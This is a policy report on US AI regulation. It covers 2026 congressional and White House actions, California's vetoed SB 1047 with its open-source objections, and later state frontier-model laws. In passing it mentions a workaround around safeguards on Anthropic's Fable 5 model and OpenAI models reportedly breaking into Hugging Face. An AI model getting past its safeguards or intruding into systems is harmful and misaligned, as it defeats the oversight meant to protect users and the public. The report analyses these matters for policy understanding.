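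A Senate vote shortly before the midterms depended almost entirely on whether a rule was binding. The House had voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the electricity costs of data centres, which required state regulators to consider making companies pay, but not to actually do so. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that all but four Senate Democrats then voted against advancing it. "They want it optional, which means zero," said their leader, Chuck Schumer. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats accept weak rules when they see no chance of strong ones. By the autumn of 2026 they had reason to hope for strong ones, and they were fighting an election in which the issue of data centres was hurting a Republican senator in Ohio.

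### Republicans against Republicans

Even so, both parties remained divided internally. Some of the strictest AI bills in Congress have come from the Republican Josh Hawley. One, co-sponsored by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. According to *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a libertarian critique in Reason, the department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

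Reason says that Republicans tend to write bills about developing AI, while Democrats write bills about misusing it. That fit the examples it chose, but by December the main bills on frontier models came from Democrats.

Hawley and Amodei both want AI regulation, but Hawley's reasons differ from those of most safety advocates. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence. He wanted to make companies liable for recklessly designing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and users liable for recklessly deploying them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules.

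Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has tried to combine regulation with loyalty to the president. Her proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would place a duty of care on developers, and its full title includes a promise to end "regulatory interstate chaos". Republican officials in the states have been less deferential. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, a much harsher demand than anything in the White House's plans.

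Religious and family-minded conservatives mostly begin with concern about harm to children. Toscano and Stone's survey comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against a federal override of state AI laws. In one experiment, each respondent heard about a single candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and AI policy. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws, but those in the six states that the institute studied closely were hostile to such candidates.

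People's statements about how they will vote are unreliable, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and protecting children is about the easiest kind of regulation to support. Still, results like these make it hard to argue that Republican leaders resist AI rules because their voters demand it.

Some Republican resistance has no obvious link to Trump or technology investors. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring advanced models to have a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such a broad mandate might reach search engines and software that doctors use for prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

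About two weeks later, a Republican also blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Both sponsors had used a fast-track procedure that a single senator can stop, so the two objections are weak evidence of how most Republican senators would have voted.

### Democrats between bargaining and a ban

Democrats disagree mainly about how much to bargain. In July 2026 Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who works closely with the industry. According to WLRN, independent organisations licensed by the government would assess developers under the bill, and requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Warner's bill of the same month was milder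 in one respect, because it made incident reporting voluntary.

Sanders and Casar plan to ban AI systems capable of dominating humans, including by overthrowing the government, rather than let companies develop them under supervision. They can reasonably ask why an audit should entitle a company to try to build such a system. But a ban would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and the Democrats who negotiate with industry can answer that a weaker law would at least restrain some companies.

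Winning Congress has made bargaining less attractive to Democrats. After the election, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act and was prepared to advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some cooperation continues through a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members.

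Democrats are also arguing about which part of Congress should handle AI. Jeffries had declined to rule out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, AI bills will go to existing committees and may become part of those committees' old disputes. Jacobson and colleagues' theory implies that a special panel would make agreement easier, at least at first.

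### The White House's course in 2026

The administration has intervened in AI development much more than its public statements against regulation suggest. Its first moves followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Some officials then publicly compared their plans for AI oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines.

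Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the signing after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against the order overnight, and Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something that "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June, without a ceremony, he signed an order that Lennett describes as nearly identical to the cancelled draft.

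The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence. The White House added in a social media post that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

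That clause limited only the new framework, not the government's other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, which Amazon had found a way around. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company disabled customer access altogether. Anthropic replied that the workaround was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

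Two weeks later, Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for releasing future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

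For 18 days, Anthropic needed government permission to sell its best models freely, which is hard to distinguish from licensing. It is less clear whether the administration was punishing a company it disliked. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could "weaponize" such discretion against companies like Anthropic. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, which suggests officials were worried more broadly about what these systems could do. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

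In July officials considered an independent watchdog modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. In September Trump made his "hoax" remark and also blamed "Radical Left" Democrats for public concern about AI. But on 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord commits each company to having internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but still opposed federal legislation.

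*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks within 120 days. The FTC sent subpoenas requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents on recent security incidents and their safeguards, whereas signing an accord is voluntary.

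On 3 December Clayton's task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" for a board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

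### Four explanations

Elite cues, the signals that leaders send to their followers, explain how a split spreads better than how it begins, because they don't explain why a leader chose his side. The theory predicts that Republicans will move towards Trump's position once he takes one. Some 2026 polls suggest that Republican voters may have done so. Elected Republicans should have followed sooner, because they pay more attention and have more to fear from him, but Hawley, Kennedy and Florida's officials did not follow. Trump's cues were also confusing, since in a single month he signalled both that AI catastrophe was a hoax and that AI companies needed outside auditors.

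The evidence that donors chose Trump's position on AI is mixed. The best evidence that policy follows the wishes of rich people with access to the president is the cancelled signing in May. But Trump signed almost the same order 12 days later, so the pressure seems to have done little more than delay it. Investors who wanted less government interference also had little reason to welcome export controls on a commercial chatbot. Nor does donor influence easily explain why Trump rejected slower AI development in September, when the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed it.

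Beliefs about the proper role of government explain the division better. They predict that Republicans will prefer voluntary measures and Democrats compulsory ones, which matches the 2021 survey, Paul's objection, the data-centre vote and the accord. They do not predict Hawley's plan to let the Energy Department nationalise AI, or the restrictions on Anthropic. Both are easier to understand as exceptions many conservatives already make for national security and for companies they consider too powerful.

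Incidents mostly explain when politicians acted. The administration began work on its order after Anthropic announced Mythos, and members of both parties proposed bills after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. More incidents came to light in September, but they do not seem to have brought party leaders closer together. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

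Incidents probably forced leaders to act, and each party's beliefs about government probably shaped which measures it would accept. Investors close to Trump then strengthened his party's existing preference for voluntary measures. The accord overlaps with the original FRONTIER Act, since both rely on outside assessment of the companies, and the accord includes a statement that turning its commitments into law may eventually make sense. The leaders mainly disagree about whether a company should be free to refuse.

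## What did open-source developers and companies object to in California's SB 1047?

The first big legislative fight over whether AI companies should have to follow safety rules was in California in 2024, mostly among Democrats. In February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

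Open-weight developers complained that the bill would hold them responsible for what other people did with models they had already released. Whether they were right depends partly on which version of the bill is meant, because Wiener rewrote it several times.

### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. A fine-tuned (further trained) version of such a model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

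Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

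The bill required the developer to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm that later modifications might cause, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. The bill also required an outside audit every year from 2026, and required the developer to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

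The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. A violation that injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, so after a catastrophe the damages would probably have mattered far more than the penalty.

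The bill voided any disclaimer of liability for violations of the act, which was awkward for open-source developers in particular because their licences normally disclaim all liability.

### One retrained model under two versions of the bill

Suppose a developer trains a model above the thresholds and publishes the weights. Someone else downloads them, spends $50,000 retraining the model to remove its safeguards, and uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

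The bill as introduced, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, including one that appeared only after experts retrained the model. A developer that reasonably concluded there were none was exempt from most of the other duties and would not have been liable under the act if someone used the model in an attack. Otherwise, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing critical harm with the model or any derivative of it. If those safeguards fell short, a court could award damages and penalties and order the developer to delete the weights.

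This version of SB 1047 would have placed no duties on someone who modified another developer's model, although ordinary criminal law would still have applied to them. Any modified copy counted as a "derivative model", and the original developer kept the duties for it, even if the other person had spent more on retraining than the developer had spent on training.

Under the final version, the stranger again has no obligations, because $50,000 is far below $10 million. The developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and its model "materially enabled" the attack. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that under the second condition, the developer is not responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

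The final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy that a stranger fine-tuned cheaply, and the developer's lawyers would surely have pointed this out. The argument would probably have failed, because the developer also owed reasonable care over the original model and its protocol had to deal with later modifications.

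Under both versions of the bill, the developer could be liable for a stranger's attack only if it had acted unreasonably. The amendments mainly lowered the standard the developer had to meet and moved responsibility to anyone who retrained the model on a very large scale.

Setting that scale was difficult. By early June the bill released the original developer once someone had retrained the model with more than 25% of the computing power used to train it. A committee of the Assembly, the lower house, then replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much retraining. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI itself said that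 a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about one 65-millionth as many. The committee had conceded much of the open-source developers' technical point, although a change in behaviour is not the same as a new ability to attack power grids.

The shutdown duty caused even more alarm. The February text defined a full shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", but didn't specify which person. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a remote off switch into every model they published. In June the committee promised them that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". Its amendment limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but the definition still included "a covered model" without that limit. The final text applied the limit to covered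 models as well.

| Provision | February 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Retraining that makes someone a developer | None | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
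| Shutdown | All copies in "a person's" control | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a board | A board only |

### Why open-weight developers were already suspicious

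Safety groups had previously asked for much tighter limits. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, sent the Commerce Department a proposal for regulating "powerful AI systems". Under one of several possible tests, a system counted as powerful if its training used 10²³ operations. Meta had used more than that to train Llama 2, an open-weight model that researchers and small companies were already building on. Critics concluded that the proposed duties would in practice have made it illegal to publish such a model.

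In April 2024, while SB 1047 was in the state Senate, the Center for AI Policy published a complete federal bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), which proposed permits, monitoring of AI hardware, new liability rules and emergency powers. Systems trained with at least 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, would have to be registered and tested monthly. More dangerous systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Developers would face strict liability, meaning that they could owe damages even if they had been careful, and publishing the weights would be no defence. Anyone who trained a model after officials had refused a permit could go to prison.

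The bill included a clause on open-source models. It told officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model, and it forbade automatic refusals. But the criteria for a deployment permit included the applicant's plans for tracing how people used the model, preventing risky modifications and shutting the model down. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a detailed commentary supporting strong regulation, judged five of eight such criteria impossible for any open-weight developer to meet. It concluded that publishing the weights of a high-risk model would have to be illegal, and it approved of that result.

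Green-Lowe, the group's director, replied to a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that open-source projects would pay no application fees, that regulators would have to treat open approaches fairly, and that harmless systems such as weather models were exempt. These points are accurate, but they do not answer the objection, because a developer that cannot get a permit gains little from a free application.

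The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposed a less strict rule, under which developers of advanced open-weight models would have to test them in secure conditions first and take all reasonable measures to prevent harmful retraining. SB 1047 eventually required something close to this.

Safety advocates often told worried developers that nobody wanted to ban the models they were using. SB 1047 would not have banned them, since the most advanced models of 2024 had used only about a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, according to the Assembly committee. But the 2023 proposal would have banned models that developers were using, so an open-weight developer who had read it had good reason to wonder how long SB 1047's threshold would last.

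### Opponents and supporters

Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which worked on open models, told Wiener that they shared his goals but feared the bill would harm the open-source community. The AI Alliance called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. IBM and Meta had founded the alliance, so it did not speak only for small developers.

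*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by the research company Answer.AI, proposed that lawmakers regulate only the deployment of a model, which means running it as part of a product or service, and not the release of its weights. Large companies mostly deploy models and keep the weights to themselves, so rules on release affect their open competitors instead. But in the power-grid example, only the attacker deploys the dangerous model. A rule on deployment would apply only to someone already breaking the law, and nobody would have to check the model before its weights were released, which can't be undone.

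Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz both made the open-source case and had money at stake. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and could afford to train one above the thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Mistral, a French open-weight developer. OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, argued mainly that Congress should make the rules and that a state law might drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they were based.

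Two well-known computer scientists gave the objection more credibility. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote that developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off, and that universities would suffer most. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to millions of people online, argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology, just as they regulate blenders and bombs instead of electric motors. He also warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that an unelected agency could change the fine-tuning threshold and force small teams without revenue to pay for auditors.

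Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their objections included its effect on open-source development and the immaturity of the science of testing AI models. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited researchers, supported the bill and considered it a bare minimum. Musk, whose own AI company the bill was likely to regulate, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it.

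Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers for harm they carelessly caused, rather than enforce detailed precautions in advance, and it opposed creating a new agency. Wiener made many of the changes in August. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the move to "reasonable care", the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Amodei then wrote to Newsom, without endorsing the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

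### Which claims were accurate?

SB 1047 held developers responsible for their models even after they lost control of them, as critics said. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) objected that developers would be liable for major crimes that third parties committed with their models. This is partly correct, but it omits the requirement that the developer had been careless. The article's prediction that frontier open-source AI would gradually die is speculation. It would have come true only if most large open-weight models posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, or if developers were too afraid of lawsuits to publish safe ones.

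The second possibility is the better objection. A closed developer could cite its later monitoring and repairs as evidence of care, but an open-weight developer could cite only what it did before release, when it had to predict what thousands of strangers would try to do with the model. Supporters could answer that this difference in risk is real and that a law should reflect it. The sponsors said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish the weights of any covered model after testing it and reasonably finding it safe enough. The bill therefore restricted open releases, but only of models that failed this test.

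Ng's warning about the fine-tuning threshold was also accurate while the bill included the Frontier Model Division. The June text let the division change that threshold, and the $100 million minimum applied only to the original training. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum, which no agency could lower. The February version had a similar problem. It covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, so it would have applied to small companies as training became cheaper.

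Other claims were wrong, or became wrong as the bill was amended. Under the final bill, small start-ups had duties only if they spent enormous sums on training. The bill did not require off switches in downloaded models or threaten to imprison developers for honest mistakes. Early versions did require certifications under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, and in April the California Legislature added protection for developers who reported a good-faith error. The August amendments removed the perjury provisions.

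Ng and others also complained, correctly, that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were vague. A developer of open weights could not have known in advance how a court would apply them. But California's negligence law already relies on the idea of reasonable care. The Institute for Law & AI, discussing similar criticism of a later bill, observes that such complaints are not exactly wrong but easily become objections to any law.

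Supporters also described the bill inaccurately, usually by making it sound weaker than it was. The Assembly committee said in June that the bill created no state-sponsored licensing system. But the committee's own amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, which is at least similar to a licence. The final version replaced this requirement with an annual audit.

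The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the state could fine a developer only if its violation led to critical harm. Under the final text, a violation that injured one person or damaged property was enough for a fine. After the veto, thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That summary omits the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the provision that worried open-weight developers.

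News reports also sometimes made the bill sound milder than it was. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said that developers could be liable for harm from models they "directly control". The final text applied that limit to the shutdown duty but not to the duty to take reasonable care.

### Polls, votes and the veto

Both sides produced polls showing that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. By late August, about seven in ten respondents supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new agency and that small start-ups might pay tens of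 millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats". In that poll, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

Neither question was neutral, but the Chamber's was considerably worse. The institute described the bill fairly accurately but left out the arguments against it, including any effect on open-source developers. The Chamber described a danger to small start-ups that the $100 million threshold had largely removed. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the polls mainly measured their reactions to two different descriptions.

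The legislature was less divided. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Senate opposition grew even though the amendments had made the bill milder, which suggests that the summer's campaign against it had some effect. Large majorities in both chambers still voted for the bill after hearing the open-source objection.

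Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law.

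His first argument has some merit. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge chatbot, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But that is a reason to add a rule for such models, hardly to leave large ones unregulated. His second argument misses the bill's purpose. Wiener worried that a general model might help with a weapon or a cyberattack whatever its developer had sold it for, and once the weights are public, the developer does not choose where the model is used.

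### Did the open-source objection decide the outcome?

Newsom's veto message does not mention open source. Its reasoning even runs against the interests of most open-weight developers, who publish small, specialised models and would have had more to fear from a law that covered them. But Newsom had said at a technology conference earlier in September that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. It is impossible to tell whether he would have signed the bill without that concern, because he was also hearing from large companies, investors and senior members of his own party.

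The open-source objections had a much clearer influence on the bill's text. The limits on the shutdown duty, the $10 million threshold and the seat for an open-source representative on the new board all answered complaints from open-source developers. Calvin lists the fine-tuning changes under the heading "Open-source". These changes did not win over the bill's main corporate opponents. OpenAI announced its opposition about a week after Wiener published the August amendments, for reasons that had little to do with open weights.

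The objection still helped larger companies, because it let a campaign that included some of the world's richest firms and investors speak for students, academics and small start-ups, most of whom the final bill would not have directly affected. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* goes further and describes the veto as "widely seen as a way to protect OpenAI". People may have seen it that way, but that is not evidence of Newsom's motive.

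The open-source objection to SB 1047 was sincere and partly correct, though it also suited companies that wanted no state law. Mozilla and EleutherAI had no frontier model to protect, and the Assembly committee shared some of their technical doubts. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against some critics' claim that the bill was mainly a device for crippling open competitors, since OpenAI would have had reason to welcome such a bill. The veto gave the companies that wanted no state law more than most open-source developers had needed.

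*Beyond the Binary* (2026) has since proposed a compromise with several tiers of openness, in which a rigorous assessment of a model's risks determines which tiers are available to its developer. A developer that could not show a model was safe to publish in full might still share it in a more limited way, an option that SB 1047 never spelled out. State lawmakers instead settled on published safety plans, which are central to later frontier bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

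## What changed in the state laws that passed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts what California should do instead. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener reworked his new bill, SB 53, based on it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to rewrite it, which they did in early 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

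All three laws drop SB 1047's central rule, that a developer must not release a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Instead, a large developer must publish what it will do about such risks and then do it. The table draws on the bills and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
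|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, testing, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on each new model | As California, plus registration every two years | As California, plus yearly registration |
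| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Open-weight models | Covered, including some misuse of modified copies | Covered, with no special rules | Covered; developer may argue that others caused the harm | Covered, with no special rules |
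| Small developers | Exempt below the cost threshold | Short model report and incident reports, without fines | As California; university research exempt | As California |

### From liability to published plans

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan stating which capabilities it considers dangerous and what precautions they call for. The developer decides both for itself, and no official approves the plan. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to publish or follow the plan, misleads the public about it or does not report an incident. The developer may change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

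Under SB 1047, a careless developer could have owed damages for the $600 million power grid attack described earlier, which was carried out with a retrained copy of a published model. The three new laws define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. They also count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a human was in charge of this one. The developer would probably face no penalty unless it had broken its own plan, in which case California could collect at most $1 million per violation.

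The owners of the power grid could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place. The states gave up on creating a new kind of liability, but they did not grant immunity.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk that a model will help with a biological weapon, so a legal standard of care would leave judges guessing. Published plans at least let outsiders compare companies. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, which makes the law easy for them to support.

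The weakest part of SB 53 is incident reporting. A developer has to report stolen or tampered weights only if the theft or tampering kills or injures someone. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that provision. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which also covers theft that damages property.

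### Why most open-source developers are out of scope

Most open-weight developers have never trained a model with close to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the usual estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of that, to train V3, the model underlying R1. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, though the bill would not have covered R1.

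The revenue test protects the rarer company that has raised enough money to cross the computing threshold but does not yet earn much. Such a company must still publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and it must report serious incidents. But the penalty clauses for these duties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing the duties against smaller ones. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so Meta could not qualify for this protection by putting its models in a subsidiary.

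The laws also mostly settle the argument about fine-tuning, a major dispute in 2024. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold, so a small firm that downloads and retrains a frontier model does not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. Illinois words its definition a little differently, probably to the same effect.

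The original developer's responsibility for a model that someone else has modified is less clear. Three trade groups asked California to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model, but legislators did not add that. In New York, Hochul wrote in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that a developer reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The reporting rules in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act, do not include this allowance, but another clause lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

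Publishing weights counts as deployment in all three states, because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. A company of Meta's size would therefore have to publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it released the weights of a frontier model. The duty to secure weights covers only unreleased ones, so it does not conflict with publication. None of the three laws forbids the release if the assessment turns out badly, though the company's own plan might.

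### What companies got taken out

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably in its last weeks "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly committee. They dropped an outside audit that was due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside testers a company may hire to look for dangers. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year after consulting the open-source community and others.

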